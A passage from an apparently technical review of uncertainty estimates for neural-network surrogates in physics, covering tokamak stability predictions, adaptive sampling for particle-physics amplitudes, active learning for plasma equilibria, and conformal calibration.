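Kumar and colleagues also trained a network on C-Mod alone and tested it on SPARC equilibria that resembled C-Mod's. Its mean error was 18.7 per second and its mean spread 24.3, compared with 8.1 and 7.6 for a network trained on both machines. The alarm flagged 67% of the cases instead of 12%. The spread increased more than the error, so a shift between machines need not produce overconfidence.

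For a control system, the dangerous mistake is to miss a fast-growing instability. Among SPARC cases with growth rates above 100 per second, the network predicted a rate below that limit for 5.8%. Most of these missed cases had an elevated spread, but 11% of them did not. The prediction and an alarm based on the spread would therefore both miss about one fast-growing case in 160, which is why Kumar and colleagues want an independent safety monitor.

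### Adding training data where the uncertainty is large

Unlike routing and recalibration, which leave the network's predictions unchanged, adaptive sampling tries to improve them by running new simulations where the surrogate is least accurate and retraining. In *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes*, Bahl and colleagues train on an ordinary sample, find the regions with large relative errors, and draw a second sample concentrated there. Each known point adds a small Gaussian to the sampling density, with a height proportional to the error at that point.

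The training set stayed at 80,000 points in total, so any gain comes from where the points lie. For the leading-order amplitude of two gluons producing a top pair and a Higgs boson, 15,000 of the points came from the second sample. The table gives the mean relative errors, averaged over five runs.

| Amplitude | Ordinary sample | With targeted points |
|---|---|---|
| Leading order | 0.055% | 0.023% |
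| One loop, with a known spike subtracted | 0.21% | 0.15% |
| One loop, with the spike left in | 0.15% | 0.048% |

The gain in the middle row is smaller than the 0.08 percentage point variation between runs of the ordinary network, but the gains in the other two rows are clear. Moving training points could have just moved the errors elsewhere, as in *Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy in slope-stability surrogates* (2026). That evidently did not happen at leading order, where the median error also fell by more than half.

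Accuracy improved more reliably than calibration. For Higgs pairs, the targeted sample reduced errors near the energy needed to make two top quarks, but the error bars remained much too wide.

Bahl and colleagues chose the new points by measured error, which requires true amplitudes at points the network has not trained on. They mention the learned σ as an alternative, which needs no extra simulations. A constant miscalibration would not affect the selection, because multiplying every σ by the same factor leaves the sampling density unchanged. Avoiding extra simulations could matter a great deal for an amplitude that takes an hour per point, since the 15,000 new training points alone would take 1.7 years to compute one after another.

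However, σ has to be larger where the errors are larger. For the one-loop amplitude with the spike left in, Bahl and colleagues found similar problem regions whether they searched by σ or by measured error. Evidential regression gave a flat uncertainty inside the 200 GeV gap, so it would have sent no extra points there. The bumps also fall off quickly with distance, so the method returns only to regions the first sample already covered, and that sample therefore has to be large.

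Vakhshouri took the more elaborate network, trained on the old plasma shapes, and added training simulations from a pool of 6,999 new-shape equilibria, chosen either at random or where the ensemble's spread was largest. Closing half the error gap to a network trained on the whole pool took 107 guided simulations or 119 random ones, a reduction of 10%, well short of Vakhshouri's 30% target. Guided selection looked better with more simulations, since 1,000 guided ones matched the error of the network trained on all 6,999.

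Adding data can also make a surrogate worse. Thümmler and Kuroda retrained their network on the unfamiliar states that its own simulation reached, labelled by the exact solver. For the early collapse of the star, this increased the number of steps before a crash from 102 to 557. For the phase after the star's core rebounded, the same retraining made all five networks worse, and the average fell from 64 steps to 6.

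Simulations chosen for their large uncertainty can improve the network, but they are not a random sample of the inputs the surrogate will face, so conformal prediction's guarantee does not apply if they are also used to calibrate the error bars. Vakhshouri therefore reserved 30 randomly chosen simulations in every run for calibration alone. With guided selection, coverage averaged between 90% and 93%, although it fell to 81% in one repeat.
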